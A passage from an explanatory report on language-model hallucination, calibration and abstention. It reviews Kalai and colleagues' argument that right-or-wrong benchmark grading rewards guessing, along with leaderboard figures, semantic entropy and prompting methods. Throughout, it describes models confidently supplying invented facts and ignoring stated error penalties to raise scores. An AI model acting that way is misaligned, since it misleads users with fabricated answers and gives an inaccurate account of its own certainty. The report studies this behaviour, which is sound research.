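No choice of threshold helps if the confidence carries no information, and it may not. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence, raising the threshold reduces the answer rate but doesn't change the error rate among the answers given. Many small models are close to this. In Shen's experiments the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters on the science questions it was 0.51. Recalibration makes such confidence figures match actual accuracy, but they still don't separate right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA it raised Llama 3.3's Behavioral Alignment Score from −2.97 to 0.02, while a model that never answers scores 0.

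Better information about each case can improve the decision whether to answer. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge answers from Qwen3-14B and compared it with a calibrated filter based on the original model's own assessment. Across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the model answered 30.9% of trivia questions with the selector and 20.2% with the filter. The error rate among those answers was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. On a second set of factual questions, the unchanged selector still did better than the filter, but worse than a system that never answers.

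## Why language models answer when they do not know

A language model that lacks a fact often supplies a false one instead of abstaining. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

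*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint and then published in *Nature*, offers a two-part explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. First, they prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, leads to false statements even if the text contains none. Second, later training removes many of these errors, but some guessing survives because the tests that developers use to compare models reward it.

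### Generating text and recognising valid text

The statistical argument compares generating valid text with labelling text as valid or invalid. A pretrained model that rarely generated errors could also label text well, so where labelling is hard, the model must generate errors.

Any language model can do the labelling, because it assigns a probability to every text. Suppose there are E plausible but false texts and V valid ones. The labeller calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Its test draws half the items from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from the false texts. The theorem is

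error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where the error rate is the chance that the model generates a false text, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes a labeller can make. The first is accepting a false text. The model gives that text a probability above 1/E, but it makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second is rejecting valid texts. If the rejected texts make up 30% of the source, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives 30% of its probability to texts below the cut-off. Each valid text there gets no more than 1/E, so together they get at most V/E, and at least 30% minus V/E goes to false texts.

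Birthdays that never appeared in the training text illustrate the bound. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the labeller labels them all false. It is right on the false half of the test and wrong on the true half, so it misclassifies 50% of the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

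The bound is weak when wrong answers do not greatly outnumber right ones, as with yes/no questions. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

### Why calibration goes with errors at this stage

The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the share of the source that those texts make up. Keeping δ small is a much weaker requirement than calibration as defined at the start of this report. It involves only one cut-off, and it concerns how likely the model is to produce a text, not the confidence it expresses in an answer. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet this requirement.

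Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The training penalty is the logarithmic score, applied to text. If a model gives too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, raising all those probabilities by the same factor would lower the penalty, so training can still easily improve the model. δ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to that factor. The preprint also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining. Later training can make calibration worse.

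A model that replied "I don't know" to every birthday question would make no errors. If the source always gives a date for these people, the model has put all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so δ is 1, the bound falls below zero, and the theorem does not rule out an error rate of zero. Such a model can exist, but pretraining won't produce it, so Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A table of stored answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

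Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that has finished training should be poorly calibrated in this sense. It can still state calibrated confidence. For example, it can abstain when it doesn't know a birthday and, if asked, correctly say that its best guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, a base model's error rate depends on the share that appear exactly once in its training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. These single mentions make up 20% of the total, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

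The model may have memorised the birthdays of those 20 million people, so its errors need not be about them. Their number matters because it indicates how many other people the text missed. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If one mention in five concerns someone never mentioned elsewhere, about one future question in five will concern someone whose birthday was not in the text. A calibrated base model will still give a date, which will nearly always be wrong.

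The word "about" is needed because the theorem subtracts some correction terms. With N training examples, these are (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, 2/364 for dates, and δ. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for 1 million. For 10,000, the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is hardly above the share of facts seen once, so with enough data the bound is close to the best possible.

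The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that users' questions come from the same source as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic but expect even more errors when it fails. They cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the link between hallucinations, facts seen only once in training, and calibration.

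Some hallucinations need a different explanation. Country capitals appear many times in training data and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory predicts. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such facts less reliably than a database would. A model can also make errors because it represents a problem badly. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

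### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better for the score whenever there is any chance of being right, even 1 in 365. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher on average than an otherwise identical model that abstains.

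Taking points off for errors changes this. With the same points as in the Behavioral Alignment Score (1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error), the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when the average score is above zero. This happens when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table shows the average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

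| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |

Awarding t points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of being correct.

Examiners have long used penalties for wrong answers, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose that developers state the penalty in the question itself, which the *Nature* article calls an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. When the penalty is unstated, a model that answers often does better under some penalties and one that answers rarely does better under others, so nobody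 can say which is right. Stating it means that a single model can be best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose putting open rubrics into the main tests instead of adding more hallucination tests, which a developer can neglect with little consequence.

Kalai and colleagues examined how uncertain answers are scored on ten tests, taken from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, in which models try to repair real software and a wrong repair scores the same as an admission of failure. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that does not help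 the user gets 3 or 4, as "I don't know" probably would. Ten tests are a small sample, but developers report results on several of them when they release models.

### What happens when models know the penalty

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company article published with the preprint, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on about half the questions, while the older o4-mini answered almost all. The *Nature* article repeats the comparison in a separate run, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini, and adds a condition in which both models are told to make their best guess.

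| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature*, no instruction | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature*, no instruction | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

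In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Telling both models to guess also puts GPT-5-mini ahead, because it no longer loses points by abstaining.

The *Nature* run also suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Without instructions, it answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7% but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so it was right on roughly 9% of the extra questions. Still, more than half of the answers it gave without instructions were wrong, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it would have scored less than a model that never answers.

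The main experiment in the *Nature* article tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues ran four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The method was a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

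| Model | Not told, no penalty | Not told, penalty 1 | Told, no penalty | Told, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. When the question states the scoring, the check raises every model's score at every penalty. The gains in the "told, no penalty" column are weaker evidence for the check. Abstaining is pointless there, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers, and a second attempt can be expected to bring some improvement.

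In the columns without the check, telling the models about a penalty of 1 raised every score. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. In the same columns, Claude Opus 4.5 came last on ordinary accuracy, partly because it abstained on about a third of the questions (calculated from its first two scores). When told to guess, it nearly caught up with GPT-5 and Grok 4.

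Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9 and worded the stakes as credit for abstaining. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### Signals inside the model

Research on the internal calculations of language models suggests that a model may answer an unanswerable question because another signal overrides its default refusal, not because nothing distinguishes the question from an answerable one. In 2025 Anthropic reported finding a circuit in one of its Claude models that leads to "can't answer" by default. When the model recognises a name, a familiarity signal suppresses this circuit. The model could therefore answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*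 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which such recognition circuits misfire and produce hallucinations.

Nguyen and colleagues studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definitive answer and reading exercises that lacked the necessary passage. The researchers looked at each model's raw scores for its possible first words, and compared the highest score for a word that begins an answer with the highest for a word that begins an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to do whichever had the higher score.

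The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so it contained information about answerability. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each component of the network. They first set the dials to make the margin separate the two kinds of question as well as possible. Then they applied pressure to turn every dial up, and separately down, and noted which ones resisted. The dials resisted on a median of 5.2% of components. Components that push the model towards answering tend to be in earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining come later and often do not reverse the lead that answering already has.

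Moderately amplifying the late components cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. A small separate classifier that reads the circuit chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81% of cases, against 69% for the models' own margin, and cut wrongful abstentions to 13%. The same kind of classifier reading randomly chosen components was right in only 69% of cases, so the gain came from the circuit.

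The labels "favour answering" and "favour abstaining" are only approximate. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, the models answered more often, because they partly lost the ability to distinguish between the two kinds of question. The study covers only questions that have no available answer, so it does not explain wrong answers to ordinary questions. Its findings are compatible with the account of Kalai and colleagues, since training under right-or-wrong grading would do little to reward a model for acting on its signs of doubt. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test that account, because they did not compare models trained under different grading.

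### How much grading explains

Everyday questions aren't scored, so it is fair to doubt that test scores explain failures in ordinary use. OpenAI itself grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is indirect. Developers use scores to choose training data, methods and the models they release, and habits that raise test scores then carry over to ordinary use. However, all four models kept answering too often at penalties of 3 and 9, which complicates this explanation. A model that guessed only to collect points should stop when the instructions make guessing likely to lose points. The habit may persist without the incentive, or the models may overestimate their chance of being right, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

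Some errors also have little to do with guessing. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that was true of only one of them, and asked models which scientist was meant. In the hardest version, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of models from four developers. In many of these errors, the model answered questions about the relevant facts correctly when asked separately, but failed to apply those facts to the description. Rewarding abstention helps with such errors only if the model also has some sign that its answer is doubtful. Kalai and colleagues can attribute these errors to poor models, but their argument about incentives covers only answers the model is uncertain about.

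Users may also add to the pressure. If they prefer a model that always answers, a developer has a commercial reason to reward guessing, however leaderboards score it. Kalai and colleagues present no data on what users choose. They in effect argue that preferences depend on the stakes, and that a model which responds to a stated threshold can serve both a student who wants a best guess and an engineer who does not want one. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The company also released gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it abstains far more than o4-mini and scores slightly lower on SimpleQA accuracy. This release shows that a developer can resist the pressure to guess from leaderboards and users.

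The idea that new benchmarks would change training is still a conjecture. The *Nature* experiment used already trained models to show that open rubrics would reward a developer for adding a consistency check, but it did not train a model under the new scoring. Leaderboards would also have to adopt the change, and the preprint quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". That finding supports the case for altering the main tests, but it also suggests that the field has been slow to care about hallucination.

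Under open rubrics, a model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty and keep guessing otherwise, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one. Developers could reduce the problem by putting a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Someone would still have to choose the threshold for each use, and the model would have to follow it better than the four models in the experiment did.

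## Tests of stated confidence and abstention on factual questions

Questions with known answers give the most direct test of stated confidence, because researchers can compare each confidence figure with the result straight away. The main tests differ in whether they reward abstaining, how they count errors and where the figure comes from.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to it for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence figure, and another language model checks the answer against the key. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports accuracy and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like the expected calibration error (ECE), the RMS error compares confidence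 with accuracy in groups of cases, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. System B from the first section, which had gaps of 2.3 and 60 points, has an ECE of 25 points and an RMS error of 38.

In the first published results, models got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. By late November 2026, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard got 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up got 46.5% right with an error of 20. The table shows some of the other entries. The RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives an upper limit on the model's mean confidence.

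| Model | Right | RMS calibration error | Mean confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is as accurate as the runner-up, but its calibration error is 2.5 times as large. Claude Opus 4.7 and the much weaker Nova Pro have almost the same ceilings, so their calibration errors may differ mostly because Opus gives better answers, with little difference in how confident the two models are.

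The organisers' choice of questions exaggerates models' overconfidence. They accepted a question with a written answer only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a test made from the 300 it got wrong would show it as overconfident by 70 points. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, so the effect on them is weaker, though it remains if the same questions are hard for them.

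Mistakes in the answer key can have the same effect, because a model that is rightly sure of its answer then counts as overconfident. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 FutureHouse investigation suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated this finding, and the Center for AI Safety now maintains a version that it keeps correcting.

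The leaderboard also reports no measure of discrimination, so it doesn't show whether a model's confidence would help a user pick out wrong answers.

### Errors and abstentions on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test whose scoring accounts for abstentions. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. This is equivalent to adding 1 point for each right answer and subtracting 1 for each error, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence.

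The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Another gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60. Both have a hallucination rate of 25%, but the first is wrong on 10% of all questions and the second on 20%. Half of the second model's answers are wrong.

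At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current question set, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%. The page's headline figures are enough to calculate roughly how often two of these models were wrong, and calculated figures are marked "about" in the table.

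| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Not answered or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.1 leads Carbon by 68 to 59 when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 3 for each error, which suits a user who wants answers only above 75% confidence, Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2.

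A low hallucination rate is not very informative on its own, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In August 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the earlier question set was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it now declines, its 22 wrong answers would be out of 31 responses that weren't correct, instead of 32, and its rate would rise from 69% to 71%.

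The most accurate model has usually not had the lowest hallucination rate. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy and Claude models first for avoiding hallucination, and the best net scores were only slightly above 0. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 43 on the original questions. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the newer figures understate progress since the test came out.

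The test now also counts towards a general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had asked. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

### Output probabilities, stated figures and repeated answers

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared models' output probabilities with their stated confidence on the same questions. Four models that answer without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, took two multiple-choice tests. Kumaran measured the probability each model gave its chosen option and asked the models to state their confidence, both on a scale with ten labelled levels and as a number from 0 to 100.

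| Source of confidence | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Labelled scale | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 |

The stated figures also added very little information beyond the output probabilities. When Kumaran used all three to predict whether an answer was right, typically only about 2% of the prediction came from information that the stated figures alone supplied. The number format sometimes failed altogether. On one test, Gemma 4 gave 100 in more than 98% of cases.

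For models that reason before they answer, output probabilities lose this advantage. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations of model and test where Kumaran could compare the two. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the last few characters is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Many companies also don't give users access to output probabilities, so those users have to rely on stated confidence or repeated questioning.

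One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see how much its answers agree. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment was a simple version of this method, with each question asked twice. Semantic entropy uses more answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. Suppose it gives ten answers about a composer's birthplace.
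2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model compares them and puts two answers together if each implies the other, so "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" belong to one group. Suppose six answers mean Lyon, three Grenoble and one Paris.
3. Measure the spread. Multiply each group's share by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. Here that is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90.
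4. Abstain if the result is above a cut-off, which one chooses on questions with known answers.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten differently worded sentences that all name Lyon would also score 2.30.

Semantic entropy catches answers that the model makes up afresh each time, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it misses errors that the model repeats. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same false answer ten times and have an entropy of 0, just as it would if it repeated a correct answer. Taking more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the same model. Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct, if the question has many right answers, as "Name a river in France" does. The method also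 multiplies the computation needed for each question. Because entropy is not a probability, using it in the deferral formula requires measuring how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

The comparison of confidence sources was the first part of Kumaran's experiment, which was designed to find out what a stated confidence figure measures. In the first stage, the model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, Kumaran showed the model its own answer and had it choose between committing, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, and replying "I don't know". Kumaran could then use each confidence rating to predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it.

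Stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted whether the model was correct. On the labelled scale, the AUROC was higher for the decision than for correctness in all eight combinations of model and test, by 0.05 to 0.26. Output probabilities predicted both about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. In four reasoning models on four tests, stated confidence again predicted the decision better in 15 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16. The result also held when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the second prompt.

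A difference of this kind doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures commitment. Suppose stated confidence is only the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is below 60%. The estimate would then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it predicted whether the answer was right.

To test this rival reading, Kumaran removed from the labelled ratings everything the output probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither.

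That argument works only if the noise affects the report but not the decision. If a model misjudges its chances, reports the misjudgement and later acts on it, the misjudgement will predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran found this pattern. In some combinations the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is harder to explain as noise, but in others it was lower.

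Kumaran also examined the internal state of Gemma 4 just after it answered and before it saw the second prompt. A simple classifier applied to that state predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Shifting the internal state in the direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the part of that direction shared with output probabilities. The state therefore influences the decision, but it could represent either a readiness to commit or a poor estimate of whether the answer is right.

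On either reading, users can take high stated confidence as good evidence that the model will stand by its answer, but as much weaker evidence that the answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an earlier experiment with a similar design. In all four models tested, stated confidence was worse than calibrated output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped to predict abstention independently of those probabilities.

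### Questions that nobody can answer

A model may need to abstain because it lacks a fact or because the question has no answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, separates these reasons from a third, that answering would be harmful or breach someone's privacy. Questions without an answer include ambiguous or incomplete ones, and ones about things that no person or model could know. A confidence threshold handles these questions badly, because confidence in an answer means little when no answer could be right.

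AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline such questions. It found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining on average, possibly because this training mostly rewards models for solving problems that have a solution, which gives them little practice at concluding that there is none. A test of abstention also needs answerable questions, because a model that declines everything gets full marks on unanswerable ones, so that score alone can mislead in the same way as a hallucination rate.

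### Announcing the rewards in the prompt

If models answer too often because their training rewarded guessing, stating a different reward in the prompt might change their behaviour. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a confidence figure, states the points for each outcome and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 70%.

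A model may make fewer errors in its answers only because it abstains more, so Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess after each abstention. These guesses show how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The last column is calculated from the others using the announced points.

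| Method | Answer rate | Wrong among its answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.34 |

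For this model, I-CALM improved calibration but did slightly worse than ranking the answers by stated confidence and withholding the lowest. It did better than that ranking for the other two models. Zong and colleagues report a 28.7% improvement, averaged over all three models, on a measure equal to the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of right answers kept, minus 1.

Judged by the announced points, GPT-5 mini still answered too often under I-CALM. Its answers were right 64.5% of the time, below the 70% needed to match the 0.40 that a model would have earned by never answering. Zong and colleagues consider plain permission to say "I don't know" too restrictive because it cut the answer rate to 29%. With these points, however, it was the only one of the four methods that beat never answering. Its effect is also hard to predict, since with the same permission Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite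 answered 70% of the questions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 0.2%.

Zong and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. Announcing a reward for abstaining had the largest effect, while asking for confidence kept the models from abstaining indiscriminately.

### Abstaining more often and obeying a threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be applying the rule or just reacting to the mention of abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates these explanations in tests of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each at three stages of training. The prompt stated a threshold t and awarded t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In some runs, Moon also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

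| Change to the prompt | Effect on the share of abstentions |
|---|---|
| Adding the "I abstain" line, with t at 0.75 | from 20% to 91% |
| Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, with the line | down 0.8 points |
| Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, without the line | down 5.5 points |

The wording had a very large effect and the threshold almost none. Decisions on individual questions confirm that the models weren't applying the rule. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, because its chance of being right hasn't changed. In one of the 12 versions, the combinations of decisions on as many as 40% of the questions couldn't have come from consistent use of the rule.

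To test whether the models had failed only because they had no usable estimate of their chances, Moon showed each model a candidate answer with a stated probability of being correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Even models that became gradually more willing to answer as the probability passed the threshold could have scored about 0.22.

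These results come from small models, and larger ones respond more to the threshold. The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment generally abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%, where almost any guess is worth giving. Abstaining too little at high thresholds and too much at low ones both suggest that models interpret the number itself poorly. The rewards in I-CALM may have worked better because, as Moon reads those results, whether abstaining is rewarded at all matters more than the size of the reward.

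A program outside the model can apply the threshold t instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the probability of a "yes" into a success rate, and released the answer only if that rate was above t. Raising t can therefore never increase the number of answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the conversion was based on the test questions themselves. It did worse than that line at 0.75 when the conversion was based on one set of trivia questions and applied to another.

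### Verbal hedges

In ordinary conversation people rarely ask a model for a percentage, so the model has to express any doubt in phrases such as "probably" or "I think". Researchers can test a hedge by collecting the answers that contain it and counting how many are right. If 150 of 200 answers with "probably" are right, the word corresponds to 75% accuracy for that model on those questions. Researchers also need to check the answers without a hedge, because if those are right 75% of the time too, "probably" carries no information about whether an answer is right. Calling a hedge overconfident also requires an assumption about what probability readers take it to mean.

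Words can be as informative as numbers for expressing confidence. In Kumaran's experiment, the labelled scale separated right from wrong answers about as well as the numerical scale did, and it still varied on the test where Gemma 4 rated almost every answer 100. But the prompt asked for these labels, so the result may not apply to hedges the models add unprompted.

Hedged answers are also hard to grade. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies that decline to answer but then guess. One grader may count such a reply as an abstention and another as a wrong answer. Moon scored replies from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model twice, once by having a grader judge their content and once by checking the first sentence for an abstention phrase. At a threshold of 0.75, the difference in how the two methods treated abstentions alone changed the average score by 0.27, on a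 scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3.

### Long answers

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a serious error. If it makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, one will be false on average, and the chance that all are true is 36%. A confidence figure of 36% for the whole answer would be correct but wouldn't show which claim to check, so the figures have to apply to individual claims.

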